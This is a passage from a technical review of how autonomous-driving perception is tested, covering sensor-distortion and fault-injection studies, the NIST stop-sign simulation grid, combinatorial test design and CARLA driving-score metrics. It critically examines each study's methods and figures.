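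SegFormer and DAVE-2 are different networks with different jobs, and DAVE-2 doesn't use SegFormer's labels, so the gap between component-level and system-level tests may not explain this disagreement. A distortion can ruin the labelling of distant trees and cars while leaving the edges of the road clear enough to follow. To find out how well component-level results predict driving, a tester has to test the same system at both levels.

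### The same system on recordings and on the road

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco distorted the camera and lidar data of a Volkswagen Passat driving at 20 km/h on a 450-metre public street. Their 72 distortions, 41 for cameras and 31 for lidar, make the study one of the broadest current benchmarks. A network modelled on DAVE-2 steered the car in the camera tests. In the lidar tests, the car ran Autoware Mini, which groups lidar points into obstacles and plans a path around them. The researchers first ran both systems on a 128-second recording, then distorted the live sensor data while the car drove.

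Software that distorts sensor data on a moving car has to run quickly. Otherwise the data arrives late, and the car may fail because of the delay rather than the distortion. The researchers therefore excluded any distortion that took more than 33 milliseconds per image or 200 milliseconds per point cloud. Two detailed snow models for lidar took 22 and 36 seconds on average, so the road tests used rougher approximations such as the point-deletion formula above.

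The scores below are a selection. For cameras, the effect on the recording is the mean squared change in steering-wheel angle, in radians squared. For lidar, it is the share of obstacles found in clean data that the software still found after the data was corrupted. Both are averages over all severities.

| Distortion | Effect on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: snowflakes | 2.66 | Passed only at level 1 of 5 |
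| Camera: sample pairing | 2.08 | Failed at levels 3 to 5 |
| Camera: raindrops | 0.80 | Passed at level 5 |
| Camera: JPEG compression | 0.35 | Failed at levels 3 to 5 |
| Camera: high-pass filter | 0.10 | Failed at level 5 |
| Lidar: narrower field of view | 38% of obstacles kept | Failed at two of three levels |
| Lidar: random thinning of points | 74% kept | Passed at the highest level |
| Lidar: approximate fog | 77% kept | Failed at all three levels |
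| Lidar: impulse noise | 96% kept | Failed at all three levels |

The car still completed the route when random thinning reduced the lidar software's detections by a quarter, but it failed every time under impulse noise, which reduced them by only 4%. The likely reason is that a detection score counts every obstacle in every frame equally. Never detecting a distant car may not affect the drive, but losing a parked car for a few frames while passing it can cause a collision. Even in runs the car completed, vehicles briefly disappeared from the object list and came back, although the software detected those within 5 metres at least 94% of the time.

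The rank correlation between the effect on the recording and the failure rate on the road was 0.56 for the camera system and 0.40 for the lidar system. Part of that correlation is expected, because the comparison includes different severities of the same distortion, and stronger distortions usually do more harm both on the recording and on the road. The recording was a poor guide to the worst cases, since none of the five camera settings that were most harmful on the recording was among the five most harmful on the road, and only two of the five lidar settings were.

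The car drove only about once at each setting, on one street, so chance may account for some of the mismatches. The researchers started at the highest severity and tried a lower one only after a failure. This saves driving time but assumes that a car that passes at level 5 would also pass at level 4. Li and colleagues found that assumption unreliable for most of the autopilots they tested.

Other experiments support the finding that detection scores do not always match driving performance. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) took 100 simulated drives that had gone well, added random errors to the boxes that the perception software drew around objects, and changed nothing else. On average, 3% of the drives failed when the boxes were altered by up to 10%, 6% failed at up to 20%, and 19% failed at up to 50%. The three repeats at the highest level ranged from 9% to 29%, so these are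 rough estimates, but most drives succeeded even with large errors.

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) looked for the opposite case, in which small errors cause a crash. They gave a simulated car's planning software the true positions of all vehicles, then deleted one vehicle from that data to see whether the car would hit it. If it did, they shortened the gap in detection until they found roughly the shortest one that still caused a collision. They then used a random search to restore more detections while keeping the crash. The resulting object lists scored very highly on standard measures of detection yet led to collisions. Slightly different errors, however, usually did no harm. The results show that a high detection score cannot guarantee safe driving, but they do not show that such errors are common.

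Tests that score only the accuracy of the object lists also miss processing delays. If lidar data arrive ten times a second, the software has 100 milliseconds to process each point cloud and drops any that take longer. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) altered point clouds so that two detectors reported more objects. The detectors took up to 11.5 milliseconds longer on average, and the percentage of dropped frames rose by 9%.

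### Retraining on distorted images

Distorted images can also serve as training data. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco retrained both of their networks on distorted images and tested them in weather produced by the simulators. SegFormer's IoU rose from 0.37 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.39 to 0.65 in rain. The share of drives that DAVE-2 completed rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 42% to 78% in rain.

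The study's most striking figure, a rise from 5% to 85% under dark skies, is probably a misprint. The same table lists only seven failed drives under dark skies before retraining, and its other rows are consistent with a total of 14 roads, which would make the starting figure 50%.

Both networks also improved in clear weather, where DAVE-2 went from 64% to 78%, which suggests that distortion was not the only thing that helped. The retraining data came from scenes or roads new to the networks, and the study did not retrain a second copy on undistorted images of the same places, so some of the gain in fog and rain may come from the new scenery. DAVE-2's steering became less steady in most conditions, although that comparison covers only completed drives, and the retrained network completed more of the difficult ones.

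The 2026 road study provides better evidence because its distorted images were copies of the original training images, so they added no new places. The researchers then drove the car with real mud or raindrops on the windscreen, in low sun and on wet ground. The retrained network completed all 12 of these drives, while the original completed one. Both completed all three drives in normal conditions. Training on crude synthetic distortions clearly helped the network cope with real dirt and glare, but it trained and drove on the same street, so the result may not carry over to other roads.

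### Sensor faults in a car with both cameras and lidar

Tian, Ding and colleagues built a tool called FADE to test how well cameras and lidar make up for each other's faults in Baidu's Apollo. FADE simulates 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults, some caused by damage to the sensor and others by its surroundings.

For each fault, FADE generates 100 driving scenarios and runs each one with and without the fault. It attributes a failure to the fault only if the car drives safely without it and breaks a safety rule with it, for example by hitting something, blocking another road user, running a red light or failing to reach its destination. The run without the fault is needed because Apollo sometimes crashes even when its sensors work properly.

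A search algorithm, rather than a fixed schedule, sets the severity of the fault. It looks for the settings that bring the car closest to a collision or push it furthest from its normal path. FADE counts a fault as harmful in a scenario only if more than five settings cause a violation. The figures below show how often the search found harmful settings, averaged over ten runs, and are not estimates of how often a cracked lens would cause an accident.

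| Type of fault | Faults, with the number of scenarios out of 100 in which they caused violations |
|---|---|
| Camera damage or malfunction | Broken lens 34.2; colour noise 33.3; blur 25.0; tilted camera 0.6; displaced camera 0.6; changed lens brightness 0.5; dirt inside the camera 0.4 |
| Camera surroundings | Overexposure 28.1; covered lens 25.8; mud spots 24.9; snow grains 22.6; raindrops 10.2; shifted white balance 9.4; ice 2.7; dust 1.8; mist 0.2 |
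| Lidar damage or malfunction | Tilted lidar 95.0; displaced lidar 90.6; lost laser beams 60.8; circuit noise 51.0 |
| Lidar surroundings | Electromagnetic interference 87.4; rain, snow or mud on the surface 85.8; signals from other cars' lidar 78.6; strong light 65.7 |

Apollo performed well with a slightly misaligned camera and with mist, dust or changed brightness, but badly with faults that hide or break up the outlines of objects. Tian, Ding and colleagues also describe ice as a serious fault, but their figure of 2.7 puts it among the mild ones.

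Shifted white balance caused trouble only at traffic lights. With a reddish tint, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped, and with a yellowish tint it mistook yellow lights for green and drove through. Lidar cannot help because it does not detect colour.

Every lidar fault did more harm than any camera fault. Tilting the camera caused violations in fewer than one scenario in 100, while tilting the lidar caused them in 95. The researchers conclude that lidar data compensate for minor camera faults. This is plausible, but the figures would be the same if Apollo relied much more on lidar than on cameras. Pham, Costa and colleagues note that lidar is Apollo's main sensor and that the software waits for a lidar scan before adding camera data. Repeating the camera faults with the lidar switched off would help separate the two explanations, because frequent failures would mean the lidar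 had been compensating, while safe driving would mean the faults were too mild to matter.

The researchers' explanation for why Apollo did comparatively well with lost laser beams is weaker. They suggest that Apollo can adjust gradually as a lidar ages, but FADE injects a fault into one short drive, so the lidar did not age during the test.

Faults that affect both sensors at once are harder to compensate for. Strong light can overexpose the camera and saturate the lidar's detectors, leaving neither with good data. The researchers checked this and other simulated failures on a real car running Apollo. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, stuck confetti on it to imitate mud, moved or tilted the lidar, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of other road users.

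About 60% of the simulated violations from camera faults recurred on the real car, as did about 80% of those from a moved or tilted lidar and 92% of those from strong light. This is good evidence that many of the simulated failures were real. However, the researchers repeated only scenarios that had failed in simulation and chose only faults that had done serious harm there, so their test could not show whether FADE's model underestimates the danger of mist or dust on a real lens.

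### Tracing a crash to the perception module

A crash after a sensor fault does not show which part of the software went wrong. In Apollo, the error could be in any of four modules. The perception module passes its object list to a prediction module, which forecasts where other road users will go. A planning module then chooses a path, and a control module steers and brakes.

Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, approached this with a tool called SimsV. It compares Apollo's object list with the simulator's record of what is really there. SimsV first pairs up frames by their time stamps. Within each frame, it matches detected objects with real ones of the same class so that the total distance between the pairs is as small as possible. It then calculates three scores:

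- Precision is the share of detected objects that really exist.
- Recall is the share of real objects that Apollo detected.
- Perception rate is the share of frames in which Apollo detected one particular object.

The perception rate is useful because average recall can be the same whether detections are steady or flickering. If Apollo detects one of two pedestrians throughout a drive and never detects the other, average recall is 50%, and their perception rates are 100% and 0%. If it detects both in every other frame, average recall is still 50%, but each pedestrian has a perception rate of 50%.

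SimsV ran 1,200 short simulations, adding or moving obstacles to expose weaknesses. In the 300 that the study analysed most closely, Apollo's median recall with camera and lidar combined was 0.6, so it missed at least four in ten obstacles in half of them. The article incorrectly says six in ten. The median perception rate was 0.8 for cars but 0.3 for pedestrians.

Poor detection rarely led to a bad outcome. The researchers let the most worrying simulations continue for up to 45 seconds and found that 11 ended badly. However, they list eight collisions, one needless stop and four wrong turns, which add up to 13. Neither figure gives a crash rate, because they followed up only selected cases.

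They then traced each failure by hand. In one, Apollo hit a deer it had never detected. When they replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, the car did not crash, which is strong evidence that the perception failure caused the crash. In another, Apollo planned a path around a pedestrian, lost the detection for a few frames and planned a new path as if nobody were there. It had detected the pedestrian in only 45% of frames over the preceding four seconds. Detection became steady about half a second before the impact, too late to stop.

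Other failures had no single cause. In one type, Apollo detected a pedestrian late but slowed down in time. Its planner then had the car follow the pedestrian instead of waiting, and the car ended up in the wrong lane. Either better perception or a better planner would probably have prevented this.

Tracing failures by hand takes time, and two people might disagree about the cause. MoDitector instead uses a rule that attributes a collision to perception only if the perception error exceeded a set threshold shortly before impact while the errors of prediction, planning and control all stayed below their own thresholds. The tests used Pylot, an openly available driving system, in the CARLA simulator.

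The rule is meant to avoid counting errors in a module's input as the module's own. For prediction, MoDitector compares the predicted path with the object's actual path, after shifting the actual path by perception's position error. For planning, it checks whether the planned path hits objects at the positions the earlier modules reported, even if those positions are wrong. For control, it compares the car's actual movement with the plan.

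For perception, MoDitector calculates

error = 1 − average of [(*D* − *d*) / *D* × IoU],

where *D* is the detection range, *d* is the object's distance and IoU measures how well the detected box overlaps the true one. Suppose the range is 100 metres and the only object is a car 20 metres away, with an IoU of 0.9. The error is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The distance term is there to give nearby objects more weight, but it means that even a perfect detection of this car would have an error of 0.2. The published formula also averages over detected objects only, so a pedestrian whom the software missed completely would not raise the error at all. Much therefore depends on the threshold and on how the program handles missed objects.

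Wang and colleagues first applied the rule to collisions found by two existing search tools. They attributed 9 of the first tool's 98 collisions to perception alone and could not attribute 47 to any single module. For the second tool's 265 collisions, those counts were 6 and 190. MoDitector then searched specifically for collisions caused by a single module. It found an average of 216.7 across the four modules, 55.3 of them due to perception, while the best existing tool found 79.0 in total.

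These clear-cut cases help an engineer who has to repair one module, but they are not typical crashes. For most of the collisions that the existing tools found, the rule did not identify a single faulty module, which agrees with the mixed causes that Pham, Yang and Yang found by hand. The rule also shows only that perception made an error shortly before the collision, not that the error caused it. A stronger check is to repeat the drive with the true object list in place of the detected one. If the car no longer crashes, the perception error was necessary for the crash, even if the planner also made a mistake.

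## Recognising a stop sign in simulated fog, darkness and occlusion

In most of the tests so far, the testers chose the failure threshold themselves, such as a 30% cut in speed. Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based part of theirs on the car's stopping distance, as in the fog example. They count a correct detection of a stop sign as a failure if it comes too late for the car to stop.

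In their 2026 study, a car in the CARLA simulator drives towards a stop sign at a steady 30 mph (48.3 km/h), and five object detectors process the images from its front camera. The detectors do not control the car, so this is a component-level test, although its pass rule depends on how a whole car brakes.

### From stopping distance to pass rule

A car keeps its full speed until the system reacts. At *s* km/h it travels *s*/3.6 metres each second, so a reaction time of *r* seconds uses up *s* × *r* / 3.6 metres. Once the brakes are on, a road with friction *f* slows the car by *f* × 9.81 metres per second every second. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice that deceleration, which comes to *s*² / (254 × *f*) for a speed in km/h. Vassilev and colleagues round 254 to 250, which gives the formula from the fog example,

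*s* × *r* / 3.6 + *s*² / (250 × *f*).

With a reaction time of one second and a friction coefficient of 0.75 for dry asphalt, a car at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres before braking and 12.4 metres while braking, or 25.8 metres in all. On very slippery wet asphalt, with a coefficient of 0.25, the braking distance triples and the total is 50.7 metres. A coefficient of 0.5, as in the fog example, would give a total of 32.1 metres.

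The experiments use 25.55 metres. This is probably the measurement point closest to the calculated distance, since most of the distances in the study's results are three metres apart (22.55, 25.55, 28.55 and so on).

The five detectors are YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two sizes of DETR, and RT-DETR, a faster variant of DETR. At each distance, Vassilev and colleagues average the detectors' confidence scores for the sign. A scenario passes if the average reaches 0.75 before the car comes within 25.55 metres and never drops below 0.75 after that. The second condition catches flickering detections, which could make a car stop braking halfway.

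The threshold of 0.75 was chosen partly to limit false alarms. But every scenario contains a stop sign, so the test cannot show whether a lower threshold would cause more of them.

The rule is stricter than it looks because a detector that misses the sign contributes zero to the average. If one detector misses it, the other four need an average confidence of 0.94 for the overall average to reach 0.75. If two miss it, the highest possible average is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.6, so the scenario fails even if the other three report full confidence. The two DETR models share a design, so a weakness in that design could make both miss the sign and fail the scenario.

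This average comes from five general-purpose detectors, whereas a vehicle maker can train a detector on images from its own cameras, track objects from frame to frame and look up signs on a map. A failure is therefore evidence that the conditions are hard for common detectors, but it does not show that any particular car would have driven past the sign.

### The grid of 972 scenarios

The first set of experiments covers every combination of six factors.

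| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Cloudiness | 0%, 33%, 67% |
| Rain | 0%, 33%, 67% |
| Fog density | 0%, 33%, 67% |
| Direction of the sun | 0°, 120°, 240° |
| Height of the sun | 10° below the horizon, 23° above, 57° above |
| Occlusion | None; ambulance hiding a little of the sign; ambulance hiding more of it; fire engine behind the sign |

Five weather factors with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and four occlusion settings bring the total to 972 scenarios. The baseline is a clear day with the sun 57° above the horizon and nothing near the sign. The detectors passed it comfortably.

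A full grid allows matched comparisons. The five factors other than fog have 324 combinations, and each occurs at all three fog densities, which gives 324 sets of three scenarios that differ only in fog. Vassilev and colleagues plotted YOLOv8's average confidence at each fog density, with each curve averaging 81 scenarios. Denser fog lowered confidence in all four occlusion settings. Vassilev and colleagues identify fog density and the height of the sun as the most influential weather factors, and dense fog at night as the worst pairing.

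They ranked the weather factors mainly by the standard deviation of the predictions, which measures how far the scores spread out. A wide spread is a useful warning, but a narrow one is reassuring only when the average score is high, because the spread is also zero if all five detectors miss the sign. Ranking by spread alone could therefore underrate the most harmful conditions, though for fog the fall in confidence supports the same conclusion as the spread.

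A full grid also includes combinations that make little sense. In 216 of the 972 scenarios, rain falls from a cloudless sky. A third of the scenarios are set at night, when the direction of the sun should hardly matter, so many of them are near-repeats.

As in the distortion tests, the fog levels are software settings with no visibility given in metres. Vassilev and colleagues label the occlusion settings low, moderate and high, but these do not form a scale, because the "high" setting places a fire engine behind the sign, which camouflages the sign instead of covering it.

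A second set of 1,056 scenarios used the simulator's full range of weather. It also included trees, bushes, poles and pedestrians in front of the sign, and signs with graffiti, printed patches or altered colours.

### How late the detections came

Vassilev and colleagues report that a significant portion of the scenarios passed, but they describe individual failures instead of giving a pass rate for each level. The table lists seven of the failures. The last two columns come from applying the stopping-distance formula to the distance at which the average confidence finally reached 0.75. For experiments 156 and 438, the formula is applied to the distance at which the average confidence recovered to a steadily high value.

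| Experiment | Conditions | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it became high enough | Highest speed that allows a stop, dry road | Same, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Clear day; ambulance | About 0 | Under 13.55 m | 31 km/h | – |
| 325 | Night, 67% rain; ambulance | About 0 | 12.55 m | 29 km/h | 21 km/h |
| 330 | Day, 67% rain, 33% cloud; ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m | 26–28 km/h | 19–20 km/h |
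| 689 | Night, 33% rain, 33% fog, 67% cloud; ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m | 26–28 km/h | 19–20 km/h |
| 156 | Low sun, 100% rain, 57% fog, 100% cloud; tree | 0.70 | About 8 m | 21 km/h | 15 km/h |
| 438 | Clear day; altered sign | 0.40 | About 8 m | 21 km/h | – |
| 842 | Low sun, 71% fog; altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m | 26–28 km/h | – |

For experiment 117, the highest safe speed comes from solving

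*s* / 3.6 + *s*² / 187.5 = 13.55,

which gives *s* = 30.7 km/h, or about 19 mph. The simulated car was going 30 mph. During the one-second reaction time it would have covered 13.4 of the 13.55 metres, so it would have started braking about 15 centimetres before the sign and passed it at almost full speed. A faster reaction would not have rescued any of these seven scenarios unless it was much faster. Cutting the reaction time to half a second shortens the stopping distance only to 19.1 metres.

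The first four experiments all use the same ambulance, which hides a moderate part of the sign. The average reached 0.75 a little under 13.55 metres from the sign on a clear day, and at 11 to 12.55 metres in the three bad-weather cases. Bad weather therefore shortened this distance by a metre or two, while the ambulance had already shortened it by at least 12. The ambulance alone is enough to fail the scenario, and if it hides most of the sign until the car is close, no camera-based detector could pass. Vassilev and colleagues present experiment 689 as an example of compounding environmental challenges, but they would need to report results for the same weather with nothing in front of the sign to show what the weather contributed.

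The failures also differ in how close they came to passing. In experiment 156, the average was 0.70 at the stopping distance of 25.55 metres. Since two misses would have capped it at 0.6, at least four of the five detectors must have detected the sign despite heavy simulated rain and fog and a tree in the way. The average then rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres, fell back and fluctuated until the car was about 8 metres away. Vassilev and colleagues call this a catastrophic degradation, which describes the fluctuations better than the score at the stopping distance.

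Experiment 325 also shows a reversal. The average climbed to 0.68 at 16.55 metres, dropped to 0.55 three metres later and then recovered. By the time the drop began, the car was too close to stop from 30 mph, so the scenario had already failed because of the delay.

Experiment 438 is the strongest evidence that good weather does not guarantee detection. The sun was high and the sky was clear, but the sign had altered contrast, texture and colour. The detectors' average was about 0.65 between 43.55 and 34.55 metres, so most of them were reporting the sign well before the car had to brake. The average then fell to 0.15 at 31.55 metres, recovered to 0.40 by the stopping distance, and rose and fell once more as the car approached the sign. The result of a test at a single distance would therefore have depended heavily on the distance chosen.

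### Dry-road braking in the rain

Two thirds of the first grid, 648 scenarios, include rain, yet Vassilev and colleagues apply the dry-road stopping distance to all of them. A rainy scenario passes if the average confidence first reaches 0.75 at 30 metres and stays at least that high. But by their own figure for wet asphalt, the car would need 50.7 metres to stop, so it would slide well past the sign. Even on a less slippery road, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, it would not quite stop in time.

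Keeping the distance fixed ensures that any change in the result comes from the detectors and not from the brakes, which suits a study of how sensitive perception is to weather. But the rule then no longer shows whether the car would detect the sign in time to stop. It overestimates safety in rain, because rain lengthens the braking distance as well as making detection harder.

Testers can distinguish the two by comparing the distance at which detection becomes reliable with the stopping distance for the road and speed in question, as in the table above. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of this kind in *Perception Characteristics Distance*. It expresses a perception system's reliability as a distance under a stated decision rule and allows for randomness in the detector's output. For the wet-road case, testers would also have to start measuring from further away, because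 the distances quoted in the NIST study begin at about 44 metres.

### Two drives on a real road

Vassilev and colleagues also drove a research car towards a real stop sign, once at 10 mph and once at 25 mph. A person stood in front of the sign, partly hiding it. The same five detectors processed the images from the car's camera, and a human driver stayed in control.

At 10 mph, where the stopping distance is 5.8 metres, the average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres and mostly stayed high until the car was 12 metres away. It fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and was back above 0.75 at about 7 metres. The drive fails the rule because of this drop, although a car could still have stopped after the confidence recovered. The driver had slowed to around 5 mph during the approach, so the low confidence probably lasted about a second. The danger depends on whether the rest of the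 software keeps track of a sign it has just detected.

The 25 mph drive is a clearer failure. The average was close to zero from 39 metres down to the stopping distance of 19.8 metres, and did not reach 0.75 until just before 13 metres. On a dry road, a car can stop within 13 metres from about 30 km/h, but this one was travelling at 40 km/h.

The two drives also gave different results. At 28 metres, the detectors were confident in the slow drive but missed the sign in the fast one, even though the obstruction was supposedly the same. Each detector works on single images, so speed should affect it mainly through motion blur. The person may also have stood in a slightly different place, or the light may have changed. One drive at each speed is not enough to tell which of these caused the difference.

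The drives confirm that late detection, sudden drops in confidence and unanimous misses happen with real cameras. Neither drive included fog, rain or darkness, so the drives confirm nothing about those conditions. There was also no matching drive past an unobstructed sign, so they do not show how much of the delay the person caused. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is only qualitative, but two drives with one kind of obstruction cannot support their claim that it confirms the simulated findings "accurately reflect perception robustness in real-world contexts".

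### What simulated images get wrong

CARLA's camera stays sharp at speeds where a real one would blur, which makes the simulated test too easy. But CARLA's images are not photorealistic and its weather effects are simplified, which may make the test too hard by causing errors in detectors trained on photographs. The detectors did well in the baseline condition, so the simulated look alone does not make them fail. That result does not rule out errors caused by the look of simulated fog or rain, where the flaws might be worst.

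Experiment 690 shows that a simulated condition can fail to match the real one it represents. It combines an altered sign with what the study calls severe sun glare, but it sets the sun 10° below the horizon, where a real sun cannot shine into a camera. Elsewhere in the study, that sun height counts as night. The glare also seems to have made little difference, since the average confidence at the stopping distance was 0.40, the same as for the altered sign in clear daylight.

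A tester could measure the gap between simulated and real fog by photographing a sign in fog of known visibility, reproducing the scene in the simulator and comparing the distances at which each detector first detects the sign. If the distances match at several visibilities, the simulated fog is good enough for testing sign detection. NIST has a project to connect its research car to CARLA and evaluate the decisions of automated vehicles. That project could show how a car responds to a late or flickering detection, which the stop-sign study does not.

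### How a grid outgrows the budget

The number of scenarios in a full grid is the product of the number of levels for each factor. Adding one more factor with three levels, such as dirt on the lens, would increase the total from 972 to 2,916. Giving each of the five weather factors eight levels instead of three would produce 8⁵ × 4 = 131,072 scenarios.

Vassilev and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation because it kept them from adding factors or using finer levels. Their second set already had to leave out most combinations. Its fog settings of 57.14% and 71.43% are four sevenths and five sevenths of the maximum, which suggests that fog had eight levels. If every weather factor had eight levels, a full grid would have needed about 426,000 scenarios, instead of 1,056, to cover all 12 obstructions or altered signs and the ordinary sign with a clear view.

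For future work, they suggest random sampling or a search that starts from conditions already known to be difficult. Other researchers at NIST have long promoted a third option called combinatorial testing. Its simplest form, pairwise testing, ensures that for every two factors, each combination of their levels is tested at least once.

An example with three factors shows how this saves work. Fog, rain and the height of the sun each have three levels, numbered 0, 1 and 2. A full grid has 27 scenarios, but nine are enough to cover every pair of levels from different factors. Each of the nine has a different combination of fog and rain, and its sun level is the remainder when the sum of the fog and rain levels is divided by 3. Fog 1 with rain 1 gets sun 2, and fog 2 with rain 1 gets sun 0. Every sun level then occurs once with every fog level and once with every rain level.

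A covering array is a list of tests in which every pair of levels from different factors occurs at least once, and NIST publishes tables of the smallest ones known. The stop-sign grid has 150 such pairs, and 15 well-chosen scenarios can cover them all. At least 12 are needed, because each of the four occlusion settings has to occur with each of the three fog densities. With more factors, a covering array eliminates a larger share of the tests needed to try every combination.

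### What 15 scenarios would have found

Those 15 scenarios would very probably have exposed the main problem in the first set. All four published failures involve the same ambulance, and experiment 117 shows that it can cause a failure without adverse weather. A pairwise array includes that ambulance at least three times.

The array's 15 scenarios can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Fog density, the height of the sun and occlusion have 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations, so at least 21 go untested. If the detectors missed the sign only in dense fog, at night and with a fire engine behind it, the array would include each pair of those conditions but might never combine all three. NIST (2023) cites a report of such a failure, in which a car's sensors missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of the car's changing angle, the rain and the direction of the sun.

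A pairwise array also makes failures hard to explain. When a scenario with rain, fog, darkness and an ambulance fails, there may be no scenario that differs from it in only one factor. The tester loses the 324 matched comparisons for fog and, with so few scenarios at each level, can say little about where performance starts to decline.

How much this matters depends on how many factors a typical failure involves. According to NIST, one or two factors cause most failures in conventional software, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) cite evidence that combinations of two to four factors reveal more than 90% of software failures. They still recommend adding other methods, such as random tests, to catch the rest.

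NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a guide to combinatorial testing for driverless cars, puts the upper limit on interacting factors at about six. It cites a fatal crash involving four: a white truck, a bright sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. The guide therefore recommends covering all combinations of five to seven factors. This would save little or nothing in the stop-sign test, because the grid has only six factors. Covering every combination of six requires all 972 scenarios, and covering every combination of five requires at least 324. The method is useful when there are many more factors than the number that interact.

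### Whether the rule holds for neural networks

The evidence from conventional software may not apply to detectors, because a programming error often appears only under a specific set of conditions, while a detector's confidence can fall gradually as several mild difficulties add up.

Direct evidence from driving is limited. In *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2021) tested two steering networks with pairwise combinations of image edits. These images usually activated more of the networks' internal units than DeepTest's did, but the researchers did not count driving errors, and NIST doubts that the number of activated units indicates much about safety. NIST's guide quotes a more useful comparison of test methods for automated driving functions, by Klück, Li and colleagues (2023). Tests covering all combinations of three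 factors found every listed type of fault, while random testing and automated search did not do so in every experiment.

The most detailed count of what pairwise testing misses comes from outside driving. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four vision-language models questions about photographs. They applied five distortions to the photographs and five to the wording, each at four strengths, which made 400 combinations per question. Models answered some questions correctly under each distortion alone but wrongly under at least one combination. Pairwise arrays of 25 tests found only 51% to 57% of these questions, compared with 40% to 46% for 25 random tests and 61% to 68% for starting with the strongest distortions.

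These figures exaggerate the weakness of pairwise testing for the stop-sign grid. Wan and Wang left out every question that a single distortion could make a model fail, whereas a single ambulance was enough to make detection of the stop sign fail. But their results still undermine the idea that covering all pairs makes the remaining combinations safe. They also count against testing only the worst weather. Two of the models answered some questions correctly at all 25 maximum-strength combinations but failed between 11% and 14% of those questions at some weaker combination.

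### Predicting the combinations nobody ran

A tester can also use results from simple scenarios to predict performance in complicated ones. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) ran tests with one or two distortions and used the results to estimate performance under three or four. If distortions act independently, the combined accuracy is the product of the accuracies under each distortion. A classifier that is right 90% of the time with one distortion, 80% with another and 70% with a third should be right about 50% of the time with all three (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). Because distortions often interact, Arif et al. trained a separate model on the results for pairs to learn how accuracy departs from that rule.

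They tested this on five tasks, including German traffic signs and objects in driving images. The error in the average success rate was below 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the network. The largest error, about 11 percentage points, came where all three distortions were strong, which is also where a safety tester most needs an accurate figure.

The method would need only 84 of the stop-sign grid's 972 scenarios, made up of the baseline, 13 that change one factor and 70 that change two. Unlike a pairwise array, these would show the effect of each factor alone, such as the ambulance in clear weather or fog on an unobstructed sign. The predictions for the other 888 would be less reliable than in the original work, because Arif and colleagues measured each success rate on many different images, while each scenario in the NIST grid has only one approach to one sign. The tester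 would have to add other roads and signs to get meaningful success rates.

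## Measuring the point at which a driving agent's behaviour changes

The stop-sign grid had too few occlusion settings to show how much of the sign an ambulance must hide before the system detects it too late. Finding that point requires testing many closely spaced levels of one factor, with several runs at each level. Bulat and colleagues did this in system-level tests of seven driving agents, which are programs that steer, accelerate and brake a simulated car.

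Their design extends the simpler one in *Fail2Drive*, for which Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something the agents did not meet in training, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned agents were on average 22.8% lower on the unfamiliar routes than on the familiar ones. Pairing the routes is a sound way to show that the change caused the drop, but it can't show how much change an agent tolerates, because no conditions between the two were tested.

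### Two parked cars and a narrowing gap

Bulat and colleagues group their scenarios into families that vary one measured factor and keep the rest of the scene fixed. In their clearest example, the free width between two cars parked on opposite sides of the road shrinks in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to zero. Each agent drives each width three times, with a different random seed for the surrounding traffic each time.

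Before any agent drives, software measures the free width and labels it passable or blocked. The test car is 1.84 metres wide. Adding 13 centimetres for a mirror and 10 for clearance on each side gives a minimum of 2.30 metres. Eight of the widths are passable, and four, from 2.07 metres down to zero, are blocked. The software also loads each object into the simulator and checks that it stays within a centimetre of its intended position. In this check, seven objects intended for another family tipped over, rolled away, sank or fell through the road.

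Labelling by measurement avoids a weakness of Fail2Drive, which checks that a route is solvable by having a rule-based expert program drive it. The expert can fail on solvable routes, even though it reads the positions of objects directly from the simulator. In a family where a vending machine stuck out into the lane, the expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, although at least 2.32 metres of road was free. A tester who relied on the expert would have called the whole family impossible, but HiP-AD, a learned agent with six cameras, passed the same machine cleanly in 20 of its 36 runs.

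### How a collision can score more than a stop

CARLA benchmarks usually rank agents by a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions such as collisions. In an invented example, a blockage stands 40% of the way along a route and a collision multiplies the score by 0.6. A car that stops at the blockage scores at most 40, while one that pushes through and finishes the route scores 100 × 0.6 = 60.

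This happened with the parked cars. SimLingo, an agent that combines a front camera with a language model, hit them in all 12 runs at blocked widths and averaged 52.2 on those runs. The three agents that stopped in all 12 runs averaged 37.8, 39.1 and 40.6.

Forcing a way through doesn't always earn a higher score. The agent BridgeDrive never stopped at a blocked width either, and pushed one parked car as far as 55 metres, but its driving score averaged only 36.1. A tester therefore cannot tell from the driving score whether an agent stopped.

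Multiplying penalties also means that, on long routes, an agent with a steady rate of infractions can lose points by driving further, as Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz explain in *PlanT 2.0* (2025). If an agent incurs one penalty of 0.6 per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route, it scores 20 × 0.6² = 7.2 if it stops after 2 kilometres, but 50 × 0.6⁵ = 3.9 if it stops after 5.

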